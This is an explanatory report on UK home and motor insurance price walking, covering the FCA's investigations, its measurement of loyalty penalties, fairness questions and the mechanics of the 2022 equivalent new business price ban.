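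| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal returns | Fatter-tailed returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
| Spread 20% wider | 54% | 34% |
| Both | 87% | 50% |

If unethical strategies have no advantage in apparent returns, the program picks them no more often than chance. If their apparent returns were lower on average and no more varied, it would pick them less often. The principle therefore depends on unethical strategies appearing profitable, which is plausible in insurance pricing but not mathematically guaranteed.

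Subtracting the expected penalty from the objective removes the advantage of unethical strategies, but under the same assumptions the program would still pick one 10% of the time, because 10% of the strategies are unethical. To avoid them altogether, someone has to exclude them. Beale and colleagues suggest that in very large searches the program may need to reject unethical outcomes explicitly.

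The calculation also treats each strategy's return as an independent draw, but a pricing rule with a margin of £100 will earn almost the same as one with a margin of £101. Ten thousand such rules might be equivalent to only a few dozen independent ones, and the highest return would then be less extreme. The paper acknowledges that nearby strategies often have similar returns and that the general case needs a fuller model.

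The definition of "unethical" depends on penalties rather than harm. Price walking was legal and almost universal for years. An insurer in 2015 could reasonably have estimated the expected penalty as near zero, and if that estimate was right, the strategy would have counted as ethical no matter how much customers like Joan paid.

Price walking can be explained without the principle, which is about rare strategies that win because the search is huge. Charging stayers more than shoppers is not a rare strategy. In the example with two groups, any optimiser that can tell them apart and set separate margins will do it after trying a handful of prices. The principle fits the details of the pricing better. Among the enormous number of ways to weight 400 factors, some will earn a little more by using signs of vulnerability, and those are likely to rank near the top.

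For the same reason, Beale and colleagues advise compliance staff to rank a sample of strategies by apparent return and inspect the highest-ranked ones by hand. In their simulation with normally distributed returns and both advantages, 39% of the top 200 strategies were unethical, compared with 10% overall.

### Specified, tolerated or unnoticed

Harmful strategies can come into use in three ways, and price walking involved some of each. People may specify the strategy, a model may produce it and the people who see the results may let it continue, or a model may produce it without anyone noticing.

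The basic practice of charging a low first price and then raising it at renewal counts as a strategy that people specified. Firms could explain it, had a business reason for it, and could apply it without predicting anyone's behaviour.

The very high margins on particular customers look more like something that models found and firms tolerated. Firms that were lowering margins to fit new caps by 2019 must have known that they had been charging some people more than they were now willing to defend. When the FCA launched its market study in October 2018, it also noted that the industry was taking steps over pricing practices, and cited a publication that May by the insurers' and brokers' trade bodies. This evidence doesn't show exactly when firms knew. A firm might have seen the high margins years earlier and left them alone, or found them only when the regulator started asking.

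Some effects probably went unnoticed, especially at firms that had never reviewed their pricing factors. In a letter to insurance chief executives, the FCA (2018) warned that data used in pricing could contain information related to protected characteristics and so lead to indirect discrimination. Many firms were poorly equipped to detect such effects. The FCA reported a year later that most of the monitoring information reaching pricing committees and boards covered areas such as complaints, claims and customer service feedback, but customers who don't know they are overpaying have no reason to complain. A few firms gave no evidence that they had developed any information on how their pricing affected different groups.

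These distinctions matter for blame, but less for the rule the regulator wrote. Under the FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, a model that sets renewal prices "should not generate prices which are systematically higher" the longer a customer has stayed. A firm can fail that test whether it planned the increase, tolerated it or never noticed it.

Little is known about what individual firms knew, or when. The FCA's findings describe firms as a group and rely partly on what they told the regulator after it began investigating. The policy data show what customers paid but not who had looked at the figures. Finding out whether a given insurer chose price walking before it had a retention model, or approved it after seeing a model's output, would require the board papers and model approvals from the time.

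Firms' later statements are not much help. The FCA's *General insurance pricing attestation multi-firm review* (2022) found that some firms said their models had not differentiated between new and renewing customers even before the ban, but most of them supplied no evidence. Some may well have been right, but others may only have checked that tenure was not a model input, which would not rule out price walking through factors correlated with tenure.

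## How the practice came to light

Most of what insurers' boards knew about price walking is not public, but what the public and the regulator knew is fairly easy to establish. Consumer news covered the practice years before the FCA banned it.

### Complaints and press reports

*Insurance renewal charges under investigation by FCA* (Connolly, 2013) reported that the FCA was looking into insurers that charged existing customers more than new ones. MoneySavingExpert, the website that published the article, had been warning readers about this for years. The news came from *TSC publishes letters on insurance premiums* (Treasury Committee, 2013), an exchange between the MPs who scrutinise financial regulation, the FCA and the Association of British Insurers. Press reports about renewal prices had prompted the committee's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, to write.

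Martin Wheatley, the FCA's chief executive, replied in March 2013, days before the FCA took over from its predecessor. He promised to look at firms that "take advantage of consumers who simply accept what they offer", and said supervisors were already examining automatic renewal at several home and motor insurers. The FCA's 2013 review concerned auto-renewal terms, which can be fair as written even if the renewal price rises every year.

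Complaints showed individual prices more closely. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, can ask an insurer how it calculated a premium. Its *ombudsman news* (2018) includes the case of Mr A, a man in his eighties with dementia who was paying £1,400 a year to insure a two-bedroom terraced house. He had paid £200 when he took out the policy 15 years earlier, and the same insurer was now quoting £300 for better cover. His premium had barely changed for four years, then rose by 15% in the fifth and by similar amounts after that. The ombudsman told the insurer to refund the later increases with interest.

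Another customer, Mr D, received a renewal offer of £500 when his insurer was advertising a similar policy for £150. The ombudsman found nothing unfair, because Mr D had haggled successfully in earlier years and knew that he could. Whether a large price gap was unfair therefore depended on how well customers could protect their own interests. The ombudsman also checked whether insurers applied the same criteria to all their customers, but a firm that raised prices for everyone who seemed unlikely to leave would pass that test.

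The service received about 200 complaints a month about insurance prices, many about one-off increases, and usually found that the insurer had acted fairly. Mr A's nephew, rather than Mr A himself, complained after helping him with the household finances.

### The renewal notice trials

The FCA got its first useful data on prices from an experiment on renewal letters. *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (Adams, Baker and colleagues, 2015) tested whether better notices would lead more people to switch or negotiate. Between July 2014 and February 2015, one home insurer and two motor insurers sent over 300,000 customers different notices, assigned by a digit of the postcode or policy number. Some notices showed last year's premium next to the new one. Others used simpler language or came with a leaflet, and some customers of one motor insurer got a reminder two weeks later.

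Only showing customers last year's premium had a clear effect on switching and negotiating, and only in home insurance. It led an extra 3.2 in every hundred customers to switch or negotiate, an increase of between 11% and 18%. The increase is given as a range because the insurer's usual rate was commercially sensitive. A survey suggested one reason why so few people acted. Among the home insurer's customers who had not shopped around, only 2% thought it would have saved them more than £50. Of those who negotiated a lower price, 59% saved at least £50, although people who negotiate may also be the ones with the most to gain.

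Adams and colleagues also obtained average premiums by tenure from three home insurers. Customers who had stayed for five years paid 70% more than new ones. At the one home insurer where the researchers could check, expected claims costs did not rise with tenure, so higher risk was unlikely to explain the higher prices. Two of the three motor insurers that supplied similar data showed little sign of raising prices at renewal. The researchers warned that they could not draw conclusions about the whole market from so few firms.

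### The 2017 rule

In its 2015 consultation *Increasing transparency and engagement at renewal in general insurance markets*, the FCA proposed requiring firms to disclose last year's price. It also stated that firms know they can charge more at renewal when customers are unlikely to notice the size of the increase. The FCA confirmed the rule in a 2016 policy statement of the same title, and firms had to comply from 1 April 2017.

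Last year's price is a poor warning for the people who overpay most, because it reveals only the latest increase. Joan, the invented customer whose premium rose from £175 to £250 over five renewals, would have seen a £20 increase on her first renewal notice and a £10 increase on her fifth, when she was paying £75 more than a new customer. The FCA knew about this weakness from the home insurance trial, in which the notice prompted 4.7 in every hundred customers to act among those with the largest percentage increases, but only 1.2 among those with the smallest. It therefore required an extra message encouraging customers who had renewed four or more times to shop around.

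The FCA had also considered making firms print the price a new customer would pay, which in Joan's case would have put £175 next to £250. It accepted that this would probably reveal the kind of large gap that prompts people to switch. But it had not tested the idea, and it decided that the figure could confuse customers, cost firms more, be difficult to implement and have unintended consequences. Five years later it capped renewal offers at essentially the same figure, the equivalent new business price.

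Compliance was patchy at first. The FCA found possible breaches within months through its monitoring, and Citizens Advice, a national network of advice charities, said that many home insurers had not fully complied.

The FCA evaluated the rule in October 2019 and estimated that it was saving consumers £185 million a year, or about £4 per policy if all of the savings were in home and motor insurance. *Notice the difference*, by Frontier Economics, noted that the effect on switching was smaller than the trial had suggested, and that the pattern across home and motor was almost the opposite of the trial's. The FCA attributed lower renewal prices to firms' own response to the rule.

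The trial could not have predicted how insurers would respond to the disclosure rule. It compared customers who received different letters, and having some customers in an experiment gave an insurer little reason to rethink its prices. Once every insurer had to print last year's premium, customers became more likely to leave after a large increase. A pricing model fitted to the new data would probably recommend smaller increases, except for customers who still didn't react to them.

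The savings were probably real, but most of the problem remained. The rule took effect in April 2017, and the FCA estimated that customers on high prices could still have saved £1.2 billion in 2018.

### The 2018 review and the letter to chief executives

For its review of household insurers, the FCA requested pricing data from 18 providers that together had sold 40% of home policies in 2016, according to *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018), a report by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's general competition and consumer regulator. The providers supplied figures on margins and tenure, including breakdowns for particular groups of customers.

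The FCA found that 31% of customers had renewed at least five times. Average margins rose with each renewal, at least for the first few years, and some firms were willing to lose money on a customer until the second renewal. People over 65, people who paid monthly and people whose policies auto-renewed had stayed longer than average, while private renters with children, unemployed renters and people with low credit scores had stayed less time. Firms tended to earn higher margins on the groups that stayed longer.

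This evidence was much stronger than the 2015 figures. It covered a large part of the market, and because it measured margins, higher claims costs could not explain the pattern. But it covered only home insurance, and the results were averages that grouped long-standing customers who had just negotiated a new customer's price with those who had never questioned a renewal. Some firms could not provide data for every group the FCA asked about, and the FCA still could not say how many people paid very high prices.

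That last gap is some evidence of what boards knew, and it fits the review's finding that firms' controls were weak. Chris Woolard, then the FCA's director of strategy and competition, said in Insurance Age's *FCA points to “remarkable” insurer failings as it launches “fundamental” market review* that the FCA had found "less than we would expect" when it looked at pricing controls. Firms could still have chosen to price walk, because an insurer can set a target margin for its renewals without ever working out what it charges customers over 65.

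Wheatley's successor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to insurers' chief executives on 31 October 2018, the day the FCA published the review. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA launches package of measures to address concerns about insurance pricing practices* (2018), he told them to fix any of the problems that applied to their firms and to assess whether their pricing treated customers unfairly. He also said the FCA would expect clear lines of responsibility under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which was about to apply to insurers and makes named executives accountable for parts of the business. The letter set no limit on prices. When the FCA reviewed firms' responses a year later, it found some improvement, but the quality of their oversight varied widely.

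### The super-complaint

The consumer organisation Which? made its own estimate in 2018 by surveying 5,592 people with combined buildings and contents policies. New customers reported a median premium of £195, while those who had stayed for four to six years reported an average of £300, according to Insurance Business' *Loyal customers pay £75 more on home insurance*. The survey relied on what people said they paid. It also could not show how much of the difference came from higher margins rather than higher risk, because some long-standing customers may have had more expensive houses.

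On 28 September 2018, a month before the FCA published its review, Citizens Advice submitted a super-complaint, its first in seven years. A super-complaint is a formal complaint that some feature of a UK market is significantly harming consumers. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, only consumer bodies designated by the government can make one. The CMA then has 90 days to publish a reply saying what action it will take, if any, and why.

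Citizens Advice's *Excessive prices for disengaged consumers* called for action on the "loyalty penalty", the extra that people pay for staying with a supplier. The complaint covered mobile phones, broadband, savings, mortgages and home insurance. Citizens Advice estimated that 12.4 million people paid an extra £709 million a year in total for home insurance, or £57 each.

The estimate was less precise than it looks. Citizens Advice had asked people how long they had been with their insurer, then applied price gaps that the FCA had published in 2015 using data from only three firms. Citizens Advice had used the same source a year earlier to suggest that older customers could be overpaying by £110 a year. The CMA warned that respondents might misremember and that the price data were old and came from few insurers. It also pointed out that customers as a whole would not save the full amount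 if the gap closed, because new customers' prices would probably rise.

In its reply of 19 December, the CMA nevertheless accepted that the penalty was significant. It said that regulators, itself included, had not done enough and had relied too heavily on giving people information. It recommended that the FCA consider rules to restrict price walking, and that regulators publish the size of the loyalty penalty at each supplier. It declined to open its own market study because the FCA and the telecoms regulator Ofcom were already working on the issue.

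The FCA had already committed to investigating insurance pricing in its business plan that April, before Citizens Advice made its super-complaint, as Insurance Age reported in *FCA to launch dual pricing investigation in “a few weeks’ time”*. The super-complaint led a second regulator to state publicly that disclosure had not been enough and that the FCA should consider controlling prices.

### Why the ban took nearly nine years

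The ban came eight years and nine months after Wheatley's letter. The FCA took almost three years to investigate and propose the renewal notices, and almost three more to finalise them, introduce them and complete the home insurance review. The market study and the new rules took another three years and two months. The FCA had planned to publish the study's final report by the end of 2019, but did not do so until September 2020.

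The regulator seems to have noticed the problem early. Before the FCA opened, its chief executive had promised to look at it, and the FCA's 2015 consultation described how firms profited from inattentive customers.

A better explanation, at least until 2018, is that the FCA lacked proof that the practice was widespread and harmful. It had prices by tenure from only three home insurers. It had not looked for excess profits, and cheap first-year policies benefited people who switched. The 2018 review later suggested that some of the groups that paid lower margins were not well off. Restricting prices across the country on the basis of three firms' averages would have been risky.

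The FCA could probably have had the proof sooner. It already had the power to demand information, and insurers needed each customer's tenure, premium and expected claims cost to set prices. A data request like the one it later sent to 18 home insurance providers would have required no new technique in 2014.

Lack of proof only partly explains why the FCA chose such a mild remedy. It had considered capping renewal prices and banning introductory discounts, and a few respondents to its consultation asked for equal prices for new and existing customers, which is close to the rule it eventually adopted. The FCA replied that it did not intend to intervene in renewal pricing at that stage, but admitted that disclosure was unlikely to fully overcome customers' inertia. Trying the less intrusive remedy first was defensible, since price controls can have side effects. But it meant the FCA spent several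 years trying to make customers more attentive while firms remained free to charge the inattentive ones more.

By October 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority was sure that long-standing home insurance customers paid more on average. It still had to find out whether the same was true of motor insurance, how many people were paying very high prices, and who they were.

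## How the FCA measured the harm

For its market study, the FCA needed the price and cost of individual policies rather than averages. It asked 24 price-setting insurers and intermediaries for data on a sample of their home and motor policies from 2014 to 2018.

Each record in the FCA's dataset described one policy in one year. There were nearly 7 million home records, covering over 2 million policies, and 10 million motor records, covering nearly 4 million. The insurers in the sample wrote 76% of premiums in one market and 91% in the other. (The FCA attached these two figures to opposite markets in its report and its technical annex.)

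### Collecting the data

Each firm drew a random 3% of the customers it had on 1 July 2014, and another 3% for the same date in each of the next four years. It then supplied a record for every year in which those customers held the policy. This method oversampled long-standing customers, because someone who stayed for all five years had five chances of being selected, while someone who left within a year had one. To correct this, the FCA estimated the true mix of tenures at each firm and randomly dropped surplus records until the sample matched it.

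Expected claims costs were harder to get. Some insurers had not kept the estimates they made when they sold the policies, so the FCA asked them to rerun their old models on the old data or find a suitable approximation. Firms also numbered policies differently, so the FCA had to work out with each firm how to identify the same policy from year to year. This let it follow individual customers' prices over time, rather than only compare new customers with old ones.

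Firms' records could not show what customers knew or why they stayed, so the FCA used a survey by the consultancy London Economics and matched customers' answers to their policies. The survey covered 4,214 home and 7,493 motor customers, and the FCA could calculate a margin for 2,371 of the home customers and 5,108 of the motor customers. Only 373 of those 2,371 home customers were paying what the FCA called a high price, so the survey's findings about this smaller group are fairly rough.

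### What counted as a high price

The FCA judged each price by its customer margin, the share of the premium left after subtracting expected claims costs. The measure depends on insurers' own estimates of claims, which they calculate in different ways. It also leaves out income from add-ons and instalment plans.

For each type of policy, the FCA worked out the average margin in 2018 and the premium that a given customer would pay at that margin. It called a price "high" if it was 50% above that premium and "very high" if it was double. The average margin on combined buildings and contents insurance was 30%. For a customer with an expected claims cost of £100, this gives:

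average premium = £100 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = £142.86

high premium = 1.5 × £142.86 = £214.29

very high premium = 2 × £142.86 = £285.71

At £214.29 the customer margin is 53%, and at £285.71 it is 65%. The same calculation gives different thresholds for the other products because their average margins differ.

| Type of policy | Average margin | Margin at a high price | Margin at a very high price | Policies with high or very high prices |
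|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings only | 44% | 63% | 72% | 24% |
| Buildings and contents | 30% | 53% | 65% | 20% |
| Contents only | 57% | 71% | 79% | 37% |
| Motor | 24% | 49% | 62% | 8% |

Across the whole market, these shares come to about 4.2 million home policies and 1.9 million motor policies. The figure of 6 million policyholders comes from adding these together, so someone who paid a high price for both kinds of insurance would count twice. If these customers had paid the average margin for their type of policy, they would have saved £750 million on home insurance and over £500 million on motor, which the FCA's summary gives as £1.2 billion in total. The average saving would have been roughly £180 per home policy and £260 per motor policy.

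The FCA set the thresholds well above the average because a customer on a high margin may have had a discount in earlier years, which the firm then needs to recover. As a result, the count misses many people whose premiums had risen through price walking. Joan, the invented customer from earlier, pays £250 after five renewals on an expected claims cost of £150. The average premium for her risk would be £214.29, so she pays only 17% more than average and is not counted among the 6 million.

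The count also includes people who may not have overpaid. Suppose an insurer adds £42.86 to every policy for expenses and profit. A customer with an expected claims cost of £100 pays £142.86, which is the average for that risk. One with an expected claims cost of £25 pays £67.86, which counts as high because the average for that risk is £35.71. This probably happened to some extent. In home insurance, after controlling for other factors, margins were 37 percentage points lower on the quarter of policies with the highest expected claims costs than on the quarter with the lowest. The high payers in the survey also tended to have below-average expected claims costs.

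The 6 million figure is therefore best read as a rough measure of how many prices were far out of line with risk, and is a poor estimate of how many people price walking had harmed.

### Margins and tenure

The evidence on tenure is stronger. Long-standing customers are older on average and more likely to have auto-renewal, so the FCA used a regression model to separate the effect of tenure from these characteristics. The model also controlled for the firm, the year, the type of home policy and whether the customer lived in a deprived postcode. The table shows how much higher margins were for existing customers than for new ones, in percentage points.

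| Tenure | Home | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 6 |
| 2 years | 11 | 9 |
| 3 years | 16 | 12 |
| 5 years | 23 | 17 |
| 10 years | 29 | 22 |
| More than 10 years | 32 | 24 |

(The FCA's headline figure for the last motor group was "approximately 25".) Low-risk customers do not distort these results much. When the FCA added bands of expected claims cost to the model, the figures for customers of more than ten years became 34 and 22. But prices also depended on much besides tenure. The whole model explained only 22% of the variation in home margins and 12% in motor, and customers with the same tenure often paid very different margins.

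Higher average margins among long-standing customers do not prove that firms raised anyone's price. Suppose an insurer has two equal groups of new customers. It charges one group a margin of £20 and the other £60, and never changes either. Half of the first group renews each year, compared with 90% of the second, so the average margin among the remaining customers rises each year.

| | Customers paying £20 | Customers paying £60 | Average margin |
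|---|---|---|---|
| New business | 100 | 100 | £40.00 |
| Renewal 1 | 50 | 90 | £45.71 |
| Renewal 2 | 25 | 81 | £50.57 |
| Renewal 3 | 12.5 | 72.9 | £54.15 |

The average margin rises towards £60 with each renewal, although no customer who stays ever pays a higher margin. Controlling for age or auto-renewal would remove the effect only if those characteristics identified the two groups.

The FCA could check for a change in the mix of customers because it had followed individual policies. It looked first at customers who joined in 2014 and were still with the same firm in 2018. Their median margin rose substantially for every type of insurance, and a changing mix cannot explain the rise because these were the same people throughout. Margins rose more slowly over the same period for customers who had joined in 2009.

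The FCA then compared customers who renewed with those who left. In the example, people who leave at the first renewal have an average margin of £26.67, compared with £45.71 for those who stay. The FCA found no strong evidence of such a gap in the real data. However, customers on high margins were 3% more likely to renew, which the FCA listed among the reasons for the rise in the average margin. To check whether price walking had begun to fade, it also compared customers who joined in each year from 2014 to 2017. Practices varied between firms, but across the market the newest customers' margins were still rising.

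Expenses probably don't explain the increases. The customer margin has to cover advertising and comparison site fees, which a firm pays to win a customer. If firms had passed on their costs as they arose, new customers would have had the higher margins.

### Unaware or unwilling to switch

Competition partly protects customers who knowingly pay more to avoid switching or to keep a brand, because a large enough discount from a rival would tempt them away. It offers much less protection to customers who don't shop around because they don't realise their price is high.

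The FCA reasoned that if firms were charging people for their reluctance to switch, margins should be higher for customers with high switching costs or a strong attachment to a brand. If firms were exploiting a lack of awareness, margins should be higher for customers who misunderstood the market. The FCA used the matched survey to test both predictions.

The survey measured switching costs by contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. It asked customers how much they would need to save to make switching worthwhile and how much they would spend to avoid it, and the FCA averaged the two. Switching costs had no clear relationship with margins, but brand preference did, at least in home insurance. Customers who preferred a brand they knew and trusted paid a median margin of 39%, compared with 28% for those who preferred a lower price.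 However, a well-known brand may charge all its customers more, which would produce the same gap without discrimination between them.

The survey tested people's awareness with statements about how insurance pricing works. The FCA classed people as possibly unaware if at least two of their answers suggested a misunderstanding. Up to 69% of home insurance customers paying high margins fell into this group, compared with 55% of all home insurance customers. In motor insurance, the figures were 65% and 57%.

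"Unaware" is an imprecise label for these people. About 90% of all respondents believed that new customers paid less than comparable existing ones, so most of the possibly unaware must have known that insurers did this. They seem to have been less sure how it affected their own bills. More than a third of home customers assumed that price rises were due to higher insurance costs.

There was some evidence for both explanations among the customers who paid the most. Around 20% of home customers on high margins knew they could get a better deal but thought the saving wasn't worth the hassle, compared with 12% of all home customers. Up to 25% didn't know how good their deal was because they hadn't checked for some time, again compared with 12%. It is also unclear which came first, the lack of knowledge or the high margin, since someone who hasn't shopped around for ten years will probably know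 little about current prices and will also be paying the margin of a ten-year customer.

In its final *MS18/1* findings in September 2020, the FCA still concluded that many customers on very high prices mistakenly believed their renewal offer was competitive. It also found that firms did not always give their lowest prices to people who switched regularly.

### Six questions about fairness

Measuring a price gap does not settle whether it is unfair. FCA economists had proposed a way to approach that question in July 2018, in *Price discrimination in financial services* (Starks, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018). They treated price discrimination as charging different prices to customers who cost the same to serve but differ in how much they are willing to pay. They separated procedural fairness, which concerns how a firm treats its customers, from distributive fairness, which concerns whether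 it is acceptable for some customers to pay more than others. The FCA was used to judging procedural fairness. The economists suggested six questions for judging distributive fairness.

The FCA kept the questions after a consultation and said it would first apply them in the insurance study (*Fair Pricing in Financial Services*, 2019). The scales in the table come from the FCA's *6 evidential questions to help assess concerns about fairness in price discrimination* (2018), and the last column comes from its 2019 interim report.

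| Question | Less concern | More concern | Findings for home and motor insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Wealthier people, such as those with more money than time | People who may be vulnerable, for example through low income or old age | People who do not switch or negotiate, and who know less about the market |
| How much are they harmed? | Very little | Enough to affect them significantly | £750 million in home insurance and £500 million in motor |
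| How many are harmed? | A very small minority | A significant group | 4 million in home insurance and 2 million in motor |
| How do firms discriminate? | Openly, by behaviour that people can easily change | Covertly, by characteristics that people cannot easily change | Through complex, opaque models, along with practices that discourage switching |
| Is the product essential? | No, though some people want it | Yes | The law requires motor insurance, and mortgages usually require buildings insurance |
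| Would society see it as unfair? | Few people object | Many people object, over a long period | Customers thought it wrong, Citizens Advice had complained, and the industry acknowledged concerns |

The FCA has no formula for combining the answers. It considers them "in the round" and doesn't require any particular number of them to support the same conclusion. This lets it deal with very different products, but two reasonable people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether to act.

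Price walking falls between the extremes on some of these scales. Firms charged customers more for not switching, which most customers can change, but didn't tell them that this was why they paid more. In a similar example in its 2019 statement, the FCA said that a firm targeting people who value convenience may be treating them fairly, but that it would be more concerned if the firm also used "sludge", the economist Richard Thaler's term for obstacles that discourage people from acting in their own interests. Making customers phone to cancel a policy they bought online is a fairly clear example of sludge.

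Public opinion depended on how the survey described the practice. Among home customers, 87% thought it unfair for someone who had stayed five years to pay more than a comparable new customer. But about 80% thought it fair that people who shop around save money, even though this can be the same price difference. Just over half thought it unfair for a customer to pay more if a change such as a new baby had left them too busy to shop around.

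The test of awareness also affected whether the FCA should act on its own authority. Starks and colleagues thought the basis for intervention was clear where price discrimination harmed competition or efficiency, but that if the only objection was that some people paid more than others, the FCA should consider whether the decision belonged to the government or Parliament. Insurance fell into the first category because there was evidence that unaware customers weakened competition and that firms and customers spent heavily on switching.

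### Objections to the findings

Oxera, a consultancy that advises insurers, stressed in its *GI pricing practices market study* (2019) that the FCA had found no evidence of excessive profits. This counts against the idea that insurers kept all the extra money, although the five home insurers with the largest shares of customers on high margins also had the highest operating profit margins. There was no such pattern in motor insurance.

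The overpayments also helped fund efforts to win new customers, so modest profits are not evidence that the market worked well. Home insurers spent 29% of their premiums on winning customers, including commission, compared with 7% for motor insurers. Some of that spending is useful, because somebody has to tell people about policies and sell them.

Many customers paying high prices had not been with their provider for long, which complicates the case against price walking. About a quarter of those in home insurance had been with their provider for less than four years. The share in motor insurance was nearly half, or closer to 40% using the technical annex's rounded figures. Among new customers, 13% of those with contents-only policies paid high or very high prices, as did 5% of those with combined home policies and 2% of motor customers. Some may have been low-risk customers whose premiums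 mostly covered expenses, and others may have bought without comparing prices. A rule that ties renewal prices to new business prices does not help customers whose new business price is already high.

Tenure still strongly affected how likely customers were to pay high prices. Among customers who had been with their insurer for more than ten years, 60% of those with combined home policies and 32% of those with motor policies paid high or very high prices.

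The evidence that firms overcharged vulnerable people was weaker than the FCA's summary suggested. The FCA reported that one in three high payers in its survey showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as poor health, a recent bereavement, low financial resilience or low confidence with money. That figure means little without the share among other customers, and the FCA found that none of the four types of vulnerability was consistently more common among high payers. Firms earned margins about 3 percentage points higher on home insurance customers in deprived postcodes, after controlling for other factors, but the difference fell to 1 point and was no longer statistically significant once the model included expected claims costs.

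Home customers with low resilience, those who would struggle to cope with a financial or emotional shock, paid an average margin of 44%, compared with 31% for all home customers in the survey. Home customers with household incomes below £30,000 also paid higher margins on combined policies than those with higher incomes. These differences count against the defence that cheap introductory prices make insurance affordable for poorer households, though the FCA only had data on people who were already insured.

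Older people were also overrepresented among high payers, mainly because they had stayed longer. After allowing for tenure, the FCA found no consistent evidence that they paid higher margins, which suggests that firms were not generally charging people more for being old. But an 80-year-old who pays more because they have been with the same insurer for 20 years is still harmed.

The £1.2 billion is the amount that customers paying high prices would have saved by paying the average, not the amount that customers as a whole were losing. Suppose ten customers each have an expected claims cost of £100, and the insurer needs an average premium of £142.86 to cover its costs and profit. Two pay £250 and the other eight pay £116.07. By the FCA's method, the two high payers would save £214 between them if they paid the average. But the insurer would have to charge the other eight about £27 more each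 to bring in the same income, so the ten together would save nothing.

The IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, called this a "waterbed effect" in its response to the FCA. It warned that the losers might include vulnerable people who shopped around and were not then being harmed. Oxera complained that the FCA had not explained how its possible remedies would help some customers at the expense of others. They were right to expect a trade-off. The FCA later found that prices for new customers rose after the ban.

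Customers as a group gain only if the total cost of providing insurance falls, for instance because firms spend less on winning customers from each other, or if competition reduces profits. The FCA separately estimated that its proposed remedies would save consumers £3.7 billion over ten years, then raised the figure to £4.2 billion in December 2020 after finding an error in its code. That is about £420 million a year, roughly a third of the £1.2 billion that high payers would have saved in 2018 by paying the average.

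## How the ban works, and how Ireland and US states wrote theirs

Since 1 January 2022, firms selling home and motor insurance have been banned from quoting renewing customers more than the equivalent new business price (ENBP), the price they would offer the same customers if they were new. Firms can assess risk as they did before, and the FCA did not cap prices or profits. A firm can still raise its renewal prices if it raises its prices for new customers too.

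In the earlier example of shoppers and stayers, the optimiser set a margin of £240 for stayers. Under the ban, the firm can charge that margin only if it quotes the same one to similar new customers. New customers often have rivals' quotes on the same screen, so few of them would buy.

Most of the 78 respondents who commented on the ban in the FCA's consultation supported it. Some objected that people who shopped around would pay more, including young drivers and people on low incomes. The FCA accepted that this could happen. Motor customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 and over for more than four, so lower renewal prices would mostly help older people. But the FCA argued that many prices for new customers were unsustainably low, and that less switching would reduce costs for both firms and customers.

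### Building the equivalent new business price

The FCA requires firms to compare a renewing customer with a new customer who buys through the sales channel the renewing customer first used. Someone who came from a comparison website gets that website's new business price, even if they have renewed by phone ever since. Each comparison website, chain of intermediaries and partnership scheme counts as a separate channel, and firms can divide their business further, for example by brand. If a firm has closed the channel or lost the record, it uses the channel that brings in most of its new customers.

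Offers to new customers count towards the ENBP if they have a clear cash value. Cashback, shopping vouchers, loyalty points, a free month and a free add-on all count, while toys, carbon offsetting and a chance to win back the premium do not. The FCA chose this test after an online experiment in which people found it harder to work out a policy's long-term price when it came with cash or something equivalent. Any incentive that an insurer fully or partly funds counts as its own, even if a comparison website hands it out. Insurers must also count discounts that new customers negotiate individually, and renewing customers can still haggle for a price below the ENBP.

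The draft rules would have fixed the payment method as well, so that firms compared a customer who first paid annually with new customers who paid annually. The FCA dropped this requirement. Instead, firms need an objective and reasonable basis for charging monthly payers more for the insurance itself. They also can't charge a renewing customer a higher interest rate on instalments than an equivalent new customer.

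Firms must take account of anything they learned about the customer's risk during the year, whether it raises or lowers the price. This includes data from telematics devices, which record how someone drives, even though firms would not normally have this data for a new customer. Firms told the FCA that risk often falls with tenure, partly because established customers are less likely to commit fraud. A firm cannot charge a customer more than the ENBP for never having shopped around, because that history is not information about risk.

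The calculation is least certain when a firm has information only about new customers. Some insurers give a discount to people who get a quote well before their policy starts, but a renewing customer has no quote date to use. The FCA considered making firms assume the average customer's details, or whichever details gave the renewing customer the best price, but decided that both could make prices inaccurate. It let firms choose their own approach, as long as they could show that it did not systematically disadvantage long-standing customers. For example, if most new customers get £20 off for shopping early, an insurer that assumes every renewing customer shopped late will add £20 to most renewals.

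### One renewal quote

Joan, the invented customer from earlier, paid £250 last year. She first bought her policy through a comparison website and has since made a small claim for a leak. Her insurer now has to work out the highest renewal price it can offer her.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New business price on the same website, before the claim | £190 |
| Increase that a new customer would pay for the same claim | +£25 |
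| Shopping voucher for new customers | −£20 |
| ENBP | £195 |

Joan's premium must therefore fall by at least £55, even if the insurer's retention model predicts that she would accept £265. New customers who phone the insurer might pay £210, but that price doesn't affect Joan's limit because she didn't buy her policy by phone. The rule covers add-ons separately. If new customers pay £25 for legal expenses cover, the insurer can't charge Joan more than £25 for it, so her total would be at most £220.

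The insurer does this calculation on the day it prepares the renewal notice, often a month or more before the policy ends. If it cuts its new business prices a week later, Joan may find a cheaper quote from her own insurer, even though the insurer has broken no rule. According to the FCA's guidance, a firm that amends the whole offer has to meet the ceiling again on the day it prepares the revised notice.

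A legal renewal price can also be much higher than last year's. If a customer joined at £175 and the insurer now charges equivalent new customers £230, it can charge him £230 too, a 31% increase. It could phase in the increase over several years by keeping his renewal price below the ENBP, but it could not phase in a price cut, because he would then pay more than equivalent new customers.

### Products with few new customers

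The ENBP offers little protection on a product that very few new customers buy, because the firm could set a very high new business price and lose almost no sales. The FCA therefore wrote separate rules for "closed books". These include products that new customers can't buy, and products on which new customers account for no more than 7.5% of active policies a year, or 15% if the product has been on sale for less than five years. A product that sells more than 10,000 new policies a year is never a closed book.

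The FCA first proposed a 15% threshold for every product, but its market study data showed that this would have classed several older products as closed even though they still sold well. Under the final definition, a ten-year-old product with 100,000 policies is closed if it sells 7,000 new ones a year and open if it sells 8,000.

For a closed book, the firm must look for a similar product that it or another company in its group still sells. It uses that product's ENBP, adjusted fairly for differences in the cost of the cover and service. If several products are equally similar, the firm must choose the one that gives its existing customers the best price. Firms decide what counts as similar, but must record how they decided.

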